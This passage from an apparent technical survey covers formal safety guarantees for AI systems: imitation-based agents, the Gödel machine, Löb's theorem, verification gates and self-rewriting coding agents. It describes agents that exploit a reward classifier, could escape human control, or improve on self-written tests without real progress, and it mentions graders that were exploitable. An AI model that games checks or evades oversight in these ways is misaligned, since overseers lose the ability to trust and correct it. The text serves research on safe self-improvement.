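Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable theory of the person's behaviour and gives more weight to theories with shorter programs. Each theory has a variant that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, after which the person does whatever maximises the agent's reward. If describing the event and the new behaviour takes Δ extra bits, the variant starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. When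 the event occurs, the agent can therefore switch to pursuing the reward while diverging from the imitator by roughly Δ bits, however carefully the trusted person behaved.

More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the safe limit on divergence can rise only extremely slowly.

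They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and a classifier rewarded the agent for positive feeling in the student's replies. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral was capped at 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral. It used much of the allowed divergence at the start to establish the silence, which then needed little more to maintain. With 10 nats, it managed this only part of the time.

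Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent like this, so the agent probably departed further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it rated unmodified Mixtral above the 20-nat agent in 88.7 per cent of cases. In longer conversations, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20.

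The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily push an imitation into simple behaviour that people rarely show. It doesn't test the theorem's more alarming part, in which the agent escapes human control to maximise its reward. Mixtral is not an ideal imitator, and the silent teacher did no serious harm.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible theory assigns to it. They choose the plausible theories by the same rule as the Bayesian guard. When the theories disagree, these probabilities sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. An agent within a given limit of the imitator is then also within that limit of the person, so the original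 guarantee transfers.

As with the guard, this works only if the true theory was among those considered from the start. The agent sometimes has to ask for help, though the probability of asking tends to zero over time. A limit strict enough to prevent inhuman behaviour may also exclude useful strategies that no person would think of. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a first step, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, because the same plausible theory might be missing from every model.

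## AI systems that rewrite themselves or build successors

In the cases discussed so far, people decide when to change a design, so they can redo the proof before using the new version. An AI system that rewrites its own code may change far too often for people to review each version. Either the system must prove each new version safe, or something outside it must check every version.

### The Gödel machine

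Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program acts in the world and collects rewards. Another part, the proof searcher, works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, what its makers know about the environment, and a utility function. The utility function is typically the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

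u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching).

When it finds both, it runs the new program, which may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

According to Schmidhuber's theorem, every such rewrite is globally optimal, because the right-hand side of the inequality already includes every rewrite the present searcher might find later. Suppose the machine would earn 100 without any changes, 120 with a rewrite it has just found, and 130 by waiting a day for a better one. If its axioms are true, it can't prove the inequality for the first rewrite, because 120 is less than 130, so it keeps searching.

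The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful within its limits of time and memory.

The Gödel machine's guarantee says little about safety because it concerns only the utility function. Suppose a rewrite adds 50 units of reward but brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster worth −10,000. The expected gain is 50 − 10 = 40, so the machine may adopt it. The machine may also change its utility function if the new one is provably better according to the old one. In an environment where the best policy is to repeat one simple action forever, it may delete its proof searcher. Designers could forbid some of these changes. For example, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a counterpart of the Gödel machine in which the axioms and the utility function are read-only.

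Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the conclusion requires them to be true. Consistent axioms can still describe the hardware or the environment wrongly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the machine must assume prior probabilities for different environments. These priors are arbitrary, so the machine's proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical estimates.

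### Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the benefit of making part of a machine's proof searcher twice as fast. But finding proofs sooner helps only if acting on them is a good idea, so the machine would have to prove something about the reliability of its own proofs. Löb's theorem (1955) severely limits what the machine can prove about this.

Let T be a system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □φ stand for "T proves φ". The theorem states:

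if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, a formal system T, such as Peano arithmetic, can prove "if φ has a proof in T, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. If T could prove this about the false statement 0 = 1, it would therefore also prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it can't prove that everything it proves is true.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

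1. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Write a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then φ".
2. If L has a proof, T can also prove that it has one, by checking the proof line by line. Together with L, this gives a proof of φ.
3. T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if L has a proof, then φ has a proof".
4. By the assumption, T then proves "if L has a proof, then φ". This is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
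5. Since L has a proof, T also proves φ.

### Why an agent can't approve a successor like itself

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional theories of rational action treat an agent as separate from its environment, so the agent never has to reason about itself. But an agent that builds its own successor has to do so. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which repeat like tiles.

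Suppose an agent acts only after proving in T that its action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can establish that every action b the successor takes will have a proof of safety. To conclude that the action really is safe, it needs

□safe(b) → safe(b)

for every action b. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it can already prove safe. The agent would therefore have to prove each of the successor's possible actions safe in advance, which defeats the purpose of leaving decisions to a successor. And if T did prove the formula for every action, including deleting a database, it would also prove that deleting the database is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

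An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic plus a description of the world. T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and T₂ is T₁ plus the axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true.

| Generation | System it reasons in | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₂ | One that uses T₁ |
| 2 | T₁ | One that uses T₀ |
| 3 | T₀ | None that uses T₀ |

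Suppose generation 3 proves in T₀ that opening a valve is safe, and then opens it. Generation 2 didn't foresee this action, but it could approve generation 3 because T₁ contains an axiom that proofs in T₀ are correct. Generation 1 has to be sure of all of generation 2's decisions, including the decision to build generation 3. It can be, because generation 2 acts only on proofs in T₁, and T₂ contains an axiom that those proofs are correct. Generation 3 can still act, but it has no axiom that would let it approve another agent like itself.

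A line of 100 generations would have to start with T₉₉, so the designers must fix the maximum number of generations in advance. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, even though self-improvement is meant to produce more capable systems.

### Ways round the obstacle

A method called parametric polymorphism lets every generation of agents use the same proof system. The axioms mention a whole number κ without giving its value, and an agent only has to prove that an action is safe for κ more steps. The axioms also state that if κ is greater than 0, then whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

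Suppose a successor will take over after one step and will act only on a proof that its actions are safe for κ steps. The old agent can rely on such a proof for κ − 1 steps and check the step before the handover itself, which covers the κ steps it had to prove safe. Someone outside the system can show that such proofs hold for every value of κ, and therefore that no violation ever happens. The agents themselves can't prove this, and the method doesn't obviously extend to goals that an agent should reach at some unspecified time.

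*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces provable truth with a weaker notion, assertibility. This helps when one agent must accept a second agent's judgement about a particular action. Self-modification is harder because the old version must affirm every judgement the new version might make. The paper proposes letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change.

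*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the logic of belief so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. An agent doesn't always know whether it knows something, which blocks the second step of the proof above. The agent's beliefs are based on strong evidence, so the logic suits people and similar agents better than a machine that must prove its actions safe.

An agent can also avoid the obstacle by using probabilities. It can consistently believe that its successor is 99 per cent likely to be right, even though it can't prove that the successor always is. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches proofs that some agents that maximise expected utility would. But small doubts add up over many generations, just as small chances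 of error in a world model add up over many steps.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It has a form of self-trust. Assuming that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, it already gives that statement a probability of about 90 per cent or more. But this holds only in the limit as computing time grows, and the theorem gives no bound on the error at any particular moment, so engineers can't use the theorem to limit the risk of a particular rewrite.

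### A verifier outside the system

The obstacle doesn't arise if the verifier and the specification stay outside the system and every new version must come with its own safety proof. Proof-carrying code works this way. Necula and Lee designed it in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) for operating systems that run programs from untrusted sources. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and each program must come with a proof that it follows the policy. Necula noted in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that checking the proof requires neither cryptography nor an outside authority.

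In a self-rewriting system, the running version would submit the next version with a safety proof in a fixed formal system T. If the proof is valid, the verifier installs the new version. Otherwise, the old one keeps running. No version has to prove that T is reliable, because the people who build the verifier assume this once, and further rewrites don't weaken the assumption.

The obstacle would return, however, if the specification required each version to prove that all its successors will be safe. Each proof should therefore cover only the time until the next version takes over. Suppose a tank must never hold more than 10 units, and a new version may take over only when the valve is closed and the level is at most 8. Version 1 must prove that it never lets the level exceed 10 and that it hands over only under these conditions. Version 2 can assume that it starts under these conditions,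 and must prove the same two things about itself. By induction, the level never exceeds 10, however many versions follow and however different their code is. This argument about handovers survives every rewrite, but each new version needs a new proof about its own code, which an AI system could produce by proof repair.

The guarantee still depends on a correct specification and world model, a sound verifier that the system cannot alter, and the absence of any other way to install code. Appel and Felten (2001) add that the policy must be consistent and that the host must meet its own obligations. If the policy's axioms contradict one another, any program can be "proved" safe. A fixed world model can become outdated as the system improves, since a more capable version may find actions that the designers did not consider.

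### Improvements without a proof

A sound gate will reject some good changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies gates that decide whether a new program is better than the current one. In its model, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate that requires a proof of improvement, like the Gödel machine's, rejects infinitely many real improvements. The proof would have to show that the old program never outputs 1, and because of the halting problem, no sound proof system can show this in every case where it is true.

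Moser and colleagues also construct a rewrite that defeats any gate that always returns a verdict. Like the programs that defeated Pérez-Acle's gatekeepers, the rewrite runs the gate on its own code and acts against the verdict, so it is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it. A gate that decides partly at random also fails, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

A safety gate has an easier task, because a rewrite only has to be safe, not better. But the gate can still block useful changes. Suppose a robot proposes replacing its small planning network with a much larger one. The verifier would have to reject the larger network if nobody could prove it safe, even if it were both safe and better.

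Fixing the specification also limits what self-improvement can achieve. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes making acceptable solutions easier to find from expanding the set of tasks a system can solve acceptably. In 36,864 paired runs of a program-repair agent, feedback from failed attempts reduced the number of calls to the verifier but didn't expand the set of tasks the agent could complete. Changing the agent's permissions made a new task possible, one that provably no program could have completed under the old permissions. If a self-improving system needs wider permissions, someone outside it has to decide whether they are safe.

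If running time and the number of proposals are limited, a gate can compare programs by running them, but it then measures improvement only within the time limit. In a small case of Moser and colleagues' construction, a program solves ten tasks, all too slowly to count. Each rewrite speeds up one solution and loses another. After five rewrites, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. A gate with a fixed safety specification keeps safety from drifting in this way, because every version has to meet the same limit instead of beating its predecessor, though anything the specification leaves out can still get worse.

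### Whether safety can persist through rewriting

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, makes a much stronger claim: only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate. His main theorem on this concerns a fixed update rule that turns each program into its next version. It makes three assumptions:

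- The effect of the rule depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written.
- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and the rule leaves it unsafe.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it keeps its status as safe or unsafe after the update. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

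The theorem doesn't need the last assumption, which looks odd because a system that does nothing meets most safety specifications. Rice's theorem applies to any rule of this kind that changes the status of some programs and not others. The first assumption is more restrictive, because real rewrites edit code, and the same edit can have different effects on two programs that compute the same thing.

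Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a program already known to be safe will remain safe. The theorem doesn't imply this conclusion, and one of his own examples contradicts the conclusion. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update makes it answer only the input 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always returns "not preserved" is right about all of them.

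For some other rules, no algorithm can determine whether every safe program will stay safe when it is rewritten. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 upwards, and the new version adds 1 to each of the old version's answers, except that if the old version answers 7 to some input, the new version gives no answer to that input or any larger one. Determining whether a safe program will stay safe then requires determining whether it ever answers 7, which is undecidable.

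Even under this rule, some systems can keep changing and still have a lasting certificate. For example, a program that answers 10 to every input could turn into one that always answers 11, then one that always answers 12, and so on. A short proof shows that every version answers every input, even though no two versions give the same answer.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that nobody can renew the certificate before the change, when they would need it. But a new version's code exists before anyone runs it, so designers can require a verified proof first. He accepts that his theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small set of rewrites, and that a system that must prove its actions safe will be unable to take some safe actions. His results therefore do not rule out a check that blocks every version without a proof.

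Another of his theorems states that a system can pass a check after every rewrite and be unsafe each time, if the check only observes behaviour on a finite number of inputs. The theorem doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the code, because such a verifier can establish a property for infinitely many inputs.

### Tests in place of proofs

Existing systems that rewrite themselves mostly rely on tests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) presents a coding agent that edits its own code to get better at programming. In each round, the system selects agents from an archive, has them modify themselves, and tests the new versions on programming benchmarks. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the underlying language models stay fixed, so the agents rewrite only the software around them. The procedure that selects agents and maintains the archive is also fixed.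 According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the share of tasks completed on part of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that agents' benchmark scores don't always match their potential for further self-improvement, so a high-scoring agent won't necessarily produce good successors. Their system only approximates the ideal machine of Schmidhuber, who co-authored the paper. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the system uses a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants.

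Tests are especially unreliable when the agent writes them itself. In experiments from *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), agents could improve their results on their own tests without getting better at the real task. The proposed remedy is to keep the decision to accept a change outside the agent. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent with this kind of protection. A fixed kernel grades the agent's work out of its sight and rejects any edit to the kernel's files. But two of the graders that the operator wrote were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them.

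Errors in testing also accumulate over many rewrites. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for a gate that must screen rewrites indefinitely. The probabilities of accepting a dangerous rewrite at each step must have a finite sum, while the probabilities of accepting a good one must add up to infinity. A gate that accepts 1 per cent of dangerous rewrites at every step fails the first condition. If the rate instead starts at 1 per cent and halves at each step, the total risk never exceeds 2 per cent. A sound proof gate accepts no dangerous rewrites as long as its assumptions hold, so it meets the first condition.

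Some systems from 2026 again rely partly on proofs. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) requires every new capability to pass a gate, a set of checks that the developers must specify in advance. A machine-checked proof shows that actions can't bypass the gate in a model of the software, but it doesn't cover the software itself or show that the checks are sufficient. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines a fixed language model with software that the agent can rewrite. It draws on guarantees proved for other settings, but only conjectures that they still hold when the system changes itself.
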